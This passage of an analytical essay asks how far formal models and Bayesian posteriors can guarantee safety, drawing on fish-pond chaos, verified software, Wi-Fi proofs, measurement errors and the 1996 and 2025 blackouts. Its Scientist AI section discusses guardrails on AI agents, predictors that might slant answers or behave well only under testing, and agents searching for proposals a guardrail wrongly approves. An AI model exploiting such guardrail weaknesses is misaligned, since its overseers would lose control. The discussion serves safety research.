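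She assumes that either A or B is true, so she sets w at ½. With δ = 0.1, the weak bound on an overflow is 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.05, or 1 in 50,000 a day. The shortlist contains only A and gives 1 in a million. The real figure is 1 in 1,000, and another 1,000 days like these would make her even more certain of A. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) describes the general pattern, in which the estimate of any quantity converges to its value under the closest theory.

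Sometimes the posterior doesn't settle. Suppose a coin is fair and the only two theories put heads at 80% and at 20%. Ten more heads than tails make the 80% theory 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely as the other. In 100 tosses, a fair coin gives a surplus of ten or more, in either direction, over a third of the time. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) notes that a naive Bayesian can become strongly convinced of one theory when both are equally bad. Bengio and colleagues show that, as the tosses continue, this conviction keeps switching between the two theories forever. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* gives a case where one theory is closest to the truth and has a substantial prior, yet the posterior still fails to converge to it.

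Statisticians can partly remedy this by making the learner less confident. Jewson (2026) reviews such methods in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. One raises the probability each theory gave to the data to a power below 1. With a power of 0.1, the engineer's odds of 2 million to 1 shrink to about 4 to 1, which puts Theory B back on the shortlist and gives the correct bound of 1 in 1,000. But nobody has proved that the harm bound holds for odds adjusted in this way, and after 10,000 such days the adjusted odds would again be 2 million to 1. Jewson warns that more data generally doesn't cure the effects of a wrong model.

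In the tank example, an easier remedy is to treat the meter and the overflows as separate questions and combine the best answer to each. A theory of an economy contains thousands of connected claims, and it is much harder to know which ones to separate.

### The Scientist AI argument

The harm bound also assumes a posterior that nobody can compute exactly for realistic theories. In a forum post, also titled *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent?*, one of the paper's co-authors agreed that getting such a posterior is the hard part. The post describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is hopeful that neural networks can approximate the posterior and will do so better as computing power grows.

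Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* how to train such a network and why it should be safe. The network, part of a design they call Scientist AI, takes a statement in ordinary language and estimates the probability that it is true. They worry that today's language models pick up goals of their own from imitating people and from training that rewards answers people like. A model with such goals might slant its answers to advance them.

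One of their design's two main defences is in the data. Most text enters as a record that somebody made a claim, and only measurements, proofs and program outputs enter as facts. The predictor must estimate whether each recorded claim is true. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio explained that even if many people say the Earth is flat, such a predictor need not give the claim a high probability, because a group with shared false beliefs is a better explanation, given everything else in the data.

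The other defence is that training rewards the predictor only for approaching the posterior on a fixed set of data, never for what happens after someone uses its answers. The predictor can still forecast those effects, and a guardrail uses the forecasts to withhold any answer whose release would raise the probability of a specified harm too much.

The main theorem concerns imperfectly trained predictors. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply this share. Then, at every step of training,

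probability of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that C and R are small. The paper argues that they are, but says neither can be computed directly in practice.

The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal in favour of harmful outcomes, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. The argument for a small R is that the harms in question require many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a chatbot can gradually damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

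The authors call that figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But mistakes in one network often have a common cause. If 1% of predictors failed to recognise slow manipulation at all, that failing could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and R would be at least 1% in some band. The authors accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare because it would conflict with other things the predictor has to get right. Researchers could refute a small R by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not establish that R is small.

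### Safe according to the posterior

Under the theorem's definition, a predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the probability of harm by more than a set amount. That probability comes from the Bayesian posterior, not from how often harm actually occurs. In the tank example, the posterior probability of an overflow is about 1 in a million a day. A predictor that outputs this number is honest by the paper's definition, and using it to approve fillings would count as safe, even though the tank would still overflow about once every three years.

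Bengio and colleagues write that honesty "allows for fallibility", and they leave harm from honest mistakes, due to too little data or computing power, outside the argument's scope. Their theorems don't settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. They do claim that, given their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose errors combine to let a specified harm through. That would be valuable even if the predictor were sometimes wrong, because a predictor without goals has no reason to behave well only during testing.

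Even by the posterior's estimates, checking answers one at a time may not be enough. If each of 1,000 answers raised the odds of harm by 1%, and the increases compounded, the odds would grow about 21,000-fold. A risk of one in a million would become about 2%. The paper therefore also assumes that the whole sequence of approved answers stays within an acceptable limit. According to the paper, someone has to check this assumption for each use.

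An agent behind the guardrail could also look for the predictor's mistakes. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a much smarter agent could find proposals that the guardrail wrongly approves, much as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's safety training. He answers, in part, that the predictor should estimate how reliable its own answers are and refuse questions it can't answer well. That helps where the network approximates the posterior poorly, but it wouldn't help with the tank, where the network could match the posterior perfectly and the posterior itself gives a wrong answer high probability.

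To avoid missing theories, the 2026 argument covers causal models written as programs of any length, with a prior that strongly favours short ones. It still assumes that at least one of them is correct, but this would hold for the tank, since the list would include a theory that is right about both the meter and the overflows. However, including so many theories makes the 2024 harm bound much looser. If each extra bit of description halves the prior, a theory that takes 100 bits to write down has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. With δ = 0.1, the weak bound would then multiply every theory's posterior × predicted harm by about 10³¹, which makes it vacuous for almost any real decision. The 2026 theorem avoids this problem because it doesn't use the harm bound, but as a result it doesn't limit the true probability of harm.

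## Do the models considered include the truth?

Every remedy discussed so far works only if the real system is among the possibilities somebody wrote down, whether in a detailed model, a credal set or a list of weighted theories. People who see the difference as one of degree think careful modellers can usually meet this condition by starting from well-tested science and allowing a generous margin for error. Their critics expect the real system to differ from the model in a way nobody thought to allow for. There is some evidence on how often careful people's assumptions fail, beginning with examples from pure mathematics.

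### A false assumption in mathematics

Computer scientists have proved many theorems that begin with "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true". The hypothesis, from 1999, concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions such as "x is yes, or y is no, or z is yes". The question is whether some choice of answers meets all the conditions. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis is that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

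An AI at OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and an internal Claude model found another refutation, which Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from constants and smaller factors, it is 2 to the power

n × log log n ÷ √(log n).

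The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c works.

A clique is a group of points in a network that are all joined to each other. According to one theorem, finding the largest clique takes exponential time if the hypothesis is true. That theorem is still valid, just as "if the inflow is at most 5, the tank won't overflow" stayed valid after a bigger pump was fitted, but it is no longer a reason to believe that cliques are hard to find. They may be hard to find anyway, and Fortnow points out that the new algorithm gives no new results for some other famous problems, such as the travelling salesman.

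Experts had not expected this. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow granted that such assumptions might be false but thought nobody was likely to disprove them soon. His co-blogger Bill Gasarch reviewed four of them in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). AI had just refuted three, and the fourth had turned out to be true. Two years earlier, Gasarch had written that he believed the three refuted assumptions because many people had looked for faster algorithms without success, and because he personally thought none existed. The failed searches were evidence about what people could find, and AI could find more.

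The assumptions were not far wrong, however. One was that no algorithm can use substantially fewer than n² steps to check whether three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The new algorithm takes about n^1.9992 steps, which for a billion numbers saves less than 2%, ignoring constants. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. The algorithm therefore doesn't affect predictions of how long a real computer would take that were based on the hypothesis. Gasarch suggests weaker replacements for all three assumptions, much as an engineer might widen a range after an unexpected result.

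### Three verified systems

A proof about a computer program must rely on assumptions about the network, the disk and the tools around it. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined how well such assumptions held in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These are research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several computers, and each has a machine-checked proof.

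In more than eight months of reading code and running tests, the team found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, although those are the hardest part to get right and ordinary systems have many bugs there. Eleven were in or around the "shim layer", a small body of mostly unproved code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications.

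The shim-layer bugs were model errors. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged messages that could get lost or arrive twice. A duplicate could overwrite newer data with older data. Verdi's developers assumed that a write to disk happens completely or not at all, even if the machine crashes halfway. The proof also tacitly assumed that the program would have enough memory, since it did not cover memory use. One proved function ran out of memory and crashed the server when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

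All of this was knowable. Any network engineer knows that messages go missing, and a nondeterministic model in which the network may lose, repeat or reorder messages would have included the truth. Of the three prototypes, IronFleet had the fewest unproved parts and no shim-layer bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the few hundred lines where proved and unproved code meet, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. This is a small sample, but it suggests that in software, the possibilities that models leave out cluster in places where people can look for them.

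### Wi-Fi's proven handshake

Separate proofs about parts of a system can still leave something out. When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, the two exchange four messages to agree on a secret key. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) describes a 2005 proof that this exchange produces a strong key that stays secret even if an attacker tampers with the messages. Other researchers had proved the encryption secure as long as it never reuses a "nonce", a kind of serial number, with the same key.

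In 2017, the security researcher Mathy Vanhoef showed that attackers could make devices repeat those numbers. Both proofs were still correct. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* explains that the attack doesn't violate any property proved for the handshake, since the key remains secret. But Vanhoef points out in his slides on the attack that the model of the handshake left out messages that a device resends after a delay. Nobody had proved that the handshake and the encryption were secure together.

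In assume-guarantee terms, the encryption's proof assumed something that the handshake's proof did not guarantee. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) models the handshakes, the encryption and how they interact. Its model was the first detailed enough to detect the attack, and it supports the first formal argument that the repaired protocol is secure. Better modelling did solve the problem, but only after someone had found it by other means. Engineers had also described the system in a published standard, an advantage that few modellers have.

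### Published error bars

A measurement with an error bar is a very small model of the world. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres a second for the speed of light, give or take 4. The accepted value is now 299,792, so he was off by about four times his stated uncertainty. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Henrion and Fischhoff reviewed historical measurements and recommended values of such constants and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors.

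Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity by calculating

z = |x₁ − x₂| ÷ √(u₁² + u₂²),

where x₁ and x₂ are the two results and u₁ and u₂ their stated standard uncertainties. For example, 100 ± 3 and 110 ± 4 differ by 10, the combined uncertainty is 5, and z is 2. If errors followed the familiar bell curve and scientists judged their size correctly, z would exceed 2 in 4.6% of pairs and exceed 5 in fewer than one in a million.

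| Type of measurement | Measurements | z above 2 | z above 5 | z that covers 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the bell curve | | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 2.0 |
| Medical research | 5,580 | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 8,469 | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 12,380 | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 14,097 | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Fundamental constants | 320 | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |

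Measurements of fundamental constants do surprisingly badly, though much of that comes from one of the seven constants, Newton's gravitational constant, which is hard to measure. Some of the large disagreements in the wider study were plain mistakes. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 when the true value was about 31. Others had causes nobody had thought of. At the Large Electron Positron collider near Geneva, some of the current that electric trains leaked into the ground flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbed measurements of a particle's mass for years before anyone noticed.

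However, Bailey found that large disagreements were much rarer, and the results fairly close to the bell curve, when the six most active national laboratories measured standards such as length, mass and voltage. People have spent a century learning to isolate these quantities. The same laboratories did no better than others at chemical analysis, such as finding the amount of mercury in salmon. This pattern fits the view that models differ in degree, with the controlled cases near one end.

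Disagreements as large as five standard uncertainties occur in 2 to 12% of comparisons, so a modeller who takes a range from the scientific literature and allows five either way might wrongly think her chance of error is negligible. Widening the range helps less than she would expect, since 4.2% of pairs in the comparisons between laboratories still differ by more than ten standard uncertainties.

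### From failure rates to guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues give the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ for the minimum probability that a specification proved for n steps holds in reality, where ε is the chance of a model failure per step. Over 10,000 steps, that minimum is 99% if ε is 10⁻⁶ but 37% if ε is 10⁻⁴. A controller that acts once a second completes 10,000 steps in under three hours. Keeping the minimum at 99% for a year would require an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and Bailey's data give no reason to think that anyone can be that sure of a physical assumption.

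The formula is pessimistic in that it counts every failure of the model as a violation of the specification, although many failures are harmless. It also suits errors that arise during operation better than errors present from the start. If there is a 1% chance that somebody installed the wrong pump before the first step, the guarantee can't rise above 99%, however small the later risks are.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) separated these two factors in *Probing the Improbable*, which discusses risk assessments for the Large Hadron Collider. Let A mean that the argument for safety is sound and X that the harm occurs. Then

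P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a proof puts the risk at 10⁻⁹, the argument has a flaw with probability 10⁻³, and harm has probability 10⁻² if it does. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

which is 10,000 times the proved figure. Improving the proof to 10⁻¹² would change almost nothing. A drain under the tank, which makes harm less likely when the argument fails, could reduce the total tenfold.

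Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculation. A proof checker checks only the calculation. If half of the one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw came from calculation errors, perfect checking would halve the total risk, to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The remaining risk would come from errors in the theory or the model. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb made such an error in 1954. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert.

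All these inputs are rough guesses, and one in a thousand may be too optimistic for a new system. Each of the three verified systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined had at least one bug that broke an assumption or weakened the system's guarantee. But most of those bugs could do damage only under unusual conditions, so the probability of harm given a flaw may have been low.

### Possibilities that nobody has listed

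A Bayesian can try to allow for a missing theory by adding "none of the above" to the list. Philosophers call this the catch-all hypothesis. Suppose an engineer gives her model a prior of 99% and the catch-all 1%, and then collects a year of data. To update, she needs to know how probable the data are if her model is wrong, and the catch-all doesn't specify that. The catch-all's probability stays at 1% if the data are as probable under it as under her model, rises to about 50% if they are 100 times as probable, and falls to about 0.01% if they are one hundredth as probable.

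The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed comparing only the theories that people have formulated, since the odds between those don't involve the catch-all. That helps a scientist choose between two theories, but not an engineer who needs the total probability of harm for a safety guarantee. The engineer could assume the worst and add the catch-all's full probability, say 1%, to her bound, but she would still have to defend that figure. In Bengio's scheme, a 1% catch-all that predicted certain harm would probably stay on the shortlist and block every action.

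Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, gives a historical reason for taking the catch-all seriously. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he points out that scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals. This works only if the right theory was among those they considered, and he argues that it often wasn't. According to Stanford, Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann, who each developed a theory of heredity in the nineteenth century, all failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of the time supported just as well and that later scientists accepted.

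Critics have replied that far more people now look for alternative theories. Another reply, which matters more for engineering, is that new theories usually keep the successful predictions of the old ones, so engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics. Stanford's argument therefore seems more worrying for models of a cell, which may leave out basic mechanisms, than for models of a bridge.

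The problem in the cases so far seems less profound, since nobody needed new science to think of the moon, a passing train or a message that arrives twice. Many ordinary things might interact with a system, and designers overlook some of them. Asking more people with different experience should reduce the number of omissions, though nobody can tell when none remain.

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson study how a rational person should respond when a new possibility occurs to her. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't cover this case, because it only shifts probability among possibilities she has already considered. Economists have proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which lowers the probabilities of the old possibilities to make room for the new one but keeps their ratios the same. Suppose an engineer thinks that an overflow would be caused by a surge with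 probability 2/3 and by a sticking valve with probability 1/3. If she then thinks of rain through the hatch and assigns it 10%, under the rule the surge drops to 60% and the valve to 30%.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that this can't be right in general, since a new possibility may bear on some old ones more than others. If the engineer thinks of frost instead of rain, and frost makes valves stick, she should also raise the valve's probability relative to the surge's, even though she has observed nothing.

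They also consider how to prepare for surprises. People can learn in which situations they tend to overlook things, even though they can't know what they have overlooked. Bailey's results support this, since he finds that errors from mistakes and unknown problems follow a fairly regular pattern. A laboratory could widen its error bars to match its field's record of past errors. The designers of a new kind of system have no such record, and the record of the most similar existing system may not apply.

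### Slightly wrong equations

The philosophers Roman Frigg and Seamus Bradley, with colleagues, argued in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014) that even a model with all the right variables and almost the right equations can give badly wrong probabilities. They used the example of fish in a pond.

Here is a version of their example. Let x be the fish population as a share of the most the pond can hold, and write u for x(1 − x). According to the model, next year's population is

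4u,

but the real fish follow

3.92u + 0.32u².

Starting from the same population, the model and the real population never differ by more than 0.5 percentage points after one year, which is probably less than anyone could detect by counting fish. If both start at 30%, the model gives 84.0% after one year and the real figure is 83.7%. After five years the figures are 8.8% and 9.7%, and after ten years they are 4% and 35%.

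Small errors in the starting population also grow in a chaotic system. The standard way to deal with them is to run the model from many slightly different starting points and count how often each outcome occurs. That works if the equation is right. In the pond example, suppose the forecaster knows that the starting population is within 0.001 percentage points of 30%. Every run of the model then ends the ten years between 3% and 5%, so she is practically certain of a wrong answer, and more runs make her more certain of it. Frigg and colleagues imagine people who offer bets at odds taken from such a model and can go bankrupt as a result. They conclude that when a nonlinear model has the wrong structure, its probabilities may be useless for decisions. They and others have made this argument against detailed local climate forecasts.

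Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin reply in *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments* (2016) that one pond doesn't show that climate models behave the same way, and that climate projections are mostly about long-run statistics, not the state of the system on a given date. The pond illustrates their second point, because over many years the model's population averages 50% and the real one just under 50%. A fishery that needed only the average could safely use the wrong equation.

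In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2019), Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Winsberg challenged the general claim more directly, arguing that nobody has shown the hawkmoth effect to be common among the nonlinear models that scientists use. The hawkmoth effect is sensitivity to small changes in the equations, named by analogy with the butterfly effect, which is sensitivity to small changes in the starting point. They seem right that a few examples can't show that it is common. But small changes in the equations can alter long-run behaviour too. If next year's population is 3.83u, the fish settle into a cycle that repeats every three years, but at 3.82u they never do.

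Frigg and colleagues' example is a stronger argument against trusting one equation than against using a set of them. A modeller who suspected an error of up to 0.005 a year could allow every population within that distance of the model's prediction, and her set would include the real population. But existing errors in this model can grow up to fourfold each year, so a simple bound on the total error is 0.005 after one year, 0.025 after two, 0.105 after three and 0.425 after four. After five years the bound exceeds 1, so it allows any population from zero to the pond's maximum.

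## Power grids, where the equations are known

If any large system outside a computer suits a formal model, a power grid should. It looks more promising than a fish pond because people designed nearly every part of it, its physics has been known for more than a century, and instruments record its behaviour many times a second. Dalrymple suggested balancing a grid as one possible first demonstration of his approach.

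### The swing equation

A large generator contains a heavy spinning rotor. All the generators on a connected grid turn in step, and the grid breaks apart if groups of them fall out of step. Engineers describe each rotor with the swing equation. For one generator connected to a much larger grid, it is

M × a = P − K sin δ − D × v.

Here δ is the angle by which the rotor runs ahead of the grid, v is how fast that angle changes, and a is how fast v changes. The other terms are as follows.

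- M is the rotor's inertia, so a heavier rotor changes speed more slowly.
- P is the power from the turbine, which pushes the rotor ahead.
- K sin δ is the electrical power that the generator delivers to the network, which holds the rotor back. It rises with the angle up to 90° and then falls, so K is the most the connection can carry.
- D × v is damping, which opposes any swing.

Suppose P is 0.5 and K is 1. The rotor can run steadily at 30°, where sin δ is 0.5. The powers also balance at 150°, but there a small push forward reduces the electrical power, so the rotor speeds up further and falls out of step.

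To prove that a swing stays short of this tipping point, define

E = ½Mv² − Pδ − K cos δ,

with δ in radians. By the swing equation, E changes at the rate −Dv², so it never rises if D is zero or more. E is therefore a Lyapunov function. A rotor that starts on the safe side with less than the tipping point's E can never reach it, much as a marble without enough energy can't get over the rim of a bowl.

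If lightning takes out one of several parallel lines and K drops from 1 to 0.6, the rotor is still at 30°, where E is now −0.78. That is below the value of −0.75 at the new tipping point, 124°, so the generator stays in step. The same argument works for any larger K and for K down to 0.58, so an engineer who knows only that K is at least 0.58 can prove the generator stays in step. The argument fails at 0.57.

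The proof assumes that D isn't negative and that P and K are constant, although K depends on the voltage at each end of the line. Planners' simulation models are much more detailed and include equations for turbines, voltage controls and customers' equipment. Even those models can miss things, as two blackouts show.

### August 1996

On 10 August 1996, a transmission line in the Pacific Northwest sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Five minutes later, two more lines failed, and faulty protection began to disconnect thirteen generators at the McNary power plant. Power started to swing back and forth across the western North American grid. The swings grew until the grid split into four disconnected parts, and 7.5 million customers lost power.

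Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, simulated the same sequence of failures with the planners' standard model. In the simulation, the swings died out, voltage did not decline, and frequency dipped only 60% as far as it had in the real grid. In the recordings, damping began near zero and reached −7.6% just before the breakup, a rate at which each swing is about 60% larger than the last. The grid behaved as if D in the swing equation were negative.

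The three engineers worked for the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the region's grid. They made five changes to the model.

- They replaced an oversimplified model of a direct-current link between Oregon and southern California. The old version held the link's power constant, while the real link had joined in the swings.
- They added the automatic control that raises some plants' output when frequency falls, which such simulations usually left out.
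- They removed the fast response to falling frequency from large steam turbines, because many of these take minutes to respond.
- They added the controls that had limited voltage support from plants on the lower Columbia River, and represented an operator's decision to reduce one plant's support.
- They replaced a simple formula for customers' demand with one that included motors, such as those in air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

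After the first four changes, the simulated swings still died out too quickly. After the fifth, the model's damping was −2.62% in the middle of the event, compared with −2.66% in the recordings, and −6.35% at the end, compared with −7.62%.

The fit is good, but the engineers had adjusted the model, including its formula for demand, to match this event. As with the groundwater model, errors could cancel out in the fitted data and reappear in a prediction. Testing the model on another disturbance would be fairer.

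According to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), the western grid's coordinating body then required power plants to undergo performance tests, with updates every five years. The results were used directly in model validation. Models have to be compared with the grid regularly because the grid changes. In *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation*, Allen and Kosterev (2013) warn that models "drift" from the real system as new generators and new kinds of demand appear, and that discrepancies too small to matter individually add up.

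### Solar plants and batteries

Solar plants, batteries and most modern wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose response to a disturbance depends largely on their software. In May 2021, a brief fault near Odessa, Texas, caused solar plants to cut their output by about 1,100 megawatts. In June 2022, another fault in the same area cut solar output by 1,711 megawatts and output from conventional generators by 844 megawatts.

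The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards, investigated both events. It found that the plants' models had not predicted this behaviour, and that the simulations planners normally run could not represent many of the protective functions that had acted. It found similar problems at battery plants in California. In May 2025, NERC issued an alert at its highest level, telling grid companies to improve the performance and the models of such plants.

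These failures complicate the idea that engineers understand what they build. An inverter's manufacturer can know exactly how its software responds to a fault, but the planner needs the grid model to include that behavior and the settings chosen at the site.

### The Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 because voltage rose too high. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power, such as a lightly loaded transmission line, raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

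Spain had three main ways to absorb the surplus reactive power. Operators could manually switch on coils called shunt reactors. Conventional plants had to adjust how much they absorbed as the voltage changed. Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, identifies weaknesses in all three.

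In the half hour before the blackout, power swings appeared on the grid. Operators damped them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, which lower voltage, while the swings were holding it down.

The final sequence took less than 90 seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power. |
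| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, losing 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, losing 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France trip. |

*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) shows why the first reduction in real power mattered. A plant with a typical fixed setting absorbs about 0.2 megavars of reactive power for each megawatt of real power it produces, so a cut of 500 megawatts removes about 100 megavars of absorption. The disconnection at Granada removed another 165 megavars. Each disconnection raised the voltage at other plants, whose protection systems then disconnected them too.

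The three large trips totalled 2,010 megawatts. Rouco (2026) points out in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* that Spanish rules required the grid to survive the loss of 3,000 megawatts after a fault. Automatic defences disconnected customers, as they were designed to do in a power shortage, but could not stop a cascade driven by overvoltage.

### What the operator had assumed

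Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), states that its daily calculations always assumed that every plant met its legal obligations. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the panel's final report, several large conventional generators supplied the required reactive power less than 75% of the time. The rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond and set no financial penalty for failing to respond. The panel also found that some plants' protection disconnected them at voltages they should have withstood.

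Red Eléctrica emphasizes the plants' failures, while EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) emphasizes the schedule, which had fewer voltage-controlling plants than on any other day in 2025. Two power companies, Endesa and Iberdrola, paid for that review and commissioned Rouco's analysis, so all these accounts come from interested parties or their contractors. But the explanations are compatible, because with more plants running, the grid could have tolerated poorer performance from each.

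Checking voltages only on the transmission grid could also miss the danger. When the Granada transformer tripped, the 400-kilovolt grid there was at 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's limit of 435. Albustami and Taha explain that protection equipment often measures the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, where it can be too high even when the transmission voltage is acceptable.

The official scale for grid incidents has a similar gap, which is an error of specification. It counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. An extract from the panel's report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) puts Spain's voltage more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, so by this standard Europe's first overvoltage blackout included no voltage violation in Spain.

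### How well simulations explain it

Rouco and his colleagues reconstructed the state of the Spanish grid at 12:30 and simulated the gradual disconnection of wind and solar plants in the south-west. In the simulation, voltage at one major substation rose uncontrollably once the loss reached 1,268 megawatts. By their count, the real losses were 1,085 megawatts after the second trip and 1,635 after the third, so the model places the collapse at about the right point. With the five gas plants that ran in Andalusia two days later, the grid could have lost 2,758 megawatts before voltage ran out of control.

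Power Magazine reports that in the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia would not have kept Spain in step with the rest of Europe. In the swing equation, a larger M slows the rotors' response but does not restore the electrical power that holds them in step.

These simulations explain the cascade's spread better than its start. Rouco's simulation takes the disconnections as an input. The panel could not establish why some of the 208 megawatts of smaller wind and solar plants had reduced output or disconnected in the final minute. It recommends saving a common snapshot of the European grid after every major event, which would make later simulations more accurate.

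### Which errors a range would have covered

A range of values helps only if the model contains the quantity in question. The failures in these cases divide roughly as follows.

| Case | What the model or calculation got wrong | Type | Would a range have covered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Steam turbines responded too quickly | Wrong parameter | Yes, if it included no response |
| 1996 | The direct-current link held its power constant | Wrong structure | No |
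| 1996 | Demand had no motors | Wrong structure | No |
| 1996 | Automatic control of output was missing | Omitted mechanism | No |
| Texas | Inverters' protective functions were missing | Omitted mechanism | No |
| Iberia | Conventional plants absorbed too much reactive power | Wrong parameter | Yes |
| Iberia | Plants stayed connected up to the required voltage | Wrong parameter, or omitted if the model had no protection | Only if the model included protection |
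| Iberia | Small solar plants disconnected out of the operator's sight | Omitted mechanism | Partly, through a range for net demand |
| Iberia | Operators could not switch reactors in time | Human action | Yes, as a range of delays |

The operator couldn't see the small solar plants individually, but it could have allowed for a jump of several hundred megawatts in net demand, whatever the cause. That allowance would still understate the danger if it treated the jump as unrelated to voltage, because these plants disconnect when voltage is already high.

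None of the mechanisms in the table required new physics, and somebody already understood most of them. That supports the view that grid models differ from proofs in degree, since better data and more detailed models would have removed many of the errors. But the critics are right that engineers discovered most of the errors by comparing models with recordings after something had gone wrong.

### What grid models can guarantee

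On most days, the models are good enough for operators to use in scheduling power plants. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the engineer Keith Bell's estimate of one or two major outages a year worldwide. Even on 28 April, the standard measures against power swings worked as expected. Major outages are rare partly because spare capacity and automatic protection can make up for errors in a model.

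Formal guarantees are harder to obtain. On paper, the energy argument extends to any number of generators. In the swing equation for generator i, the network term becomes a sum over the others, with one term Kᵢⱼ sin(δᵢ − δⱼ) for each generator j, and the total energy still never rises. This assumes that lines lose no power as heat, voltages stay constant and damping is never negative. Real lines do lose power, so the simple formula for E no longer works for them. A proof for thousands of idealized generators may therefore be less informative about a real grid than one for a small microgrid with realistic controls, and the number of generators alone is a poor measure of a proof's value.

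Albustami and Taha model much more of what failed in Spain, such as changing voltages, the plants' protection and the speed of each control. Their method checks whether a possible event would set off further disconnections. Where data on a plant's protection are missing, it uses bounds or does not classify the plant as safe. It was tested on a system with 2,000 buses, the points where lines and equipment meet. There it flagged every event that caused a second disconnection within the time the protection takes to act, and it never wrongly classified a plant as safe over that period.

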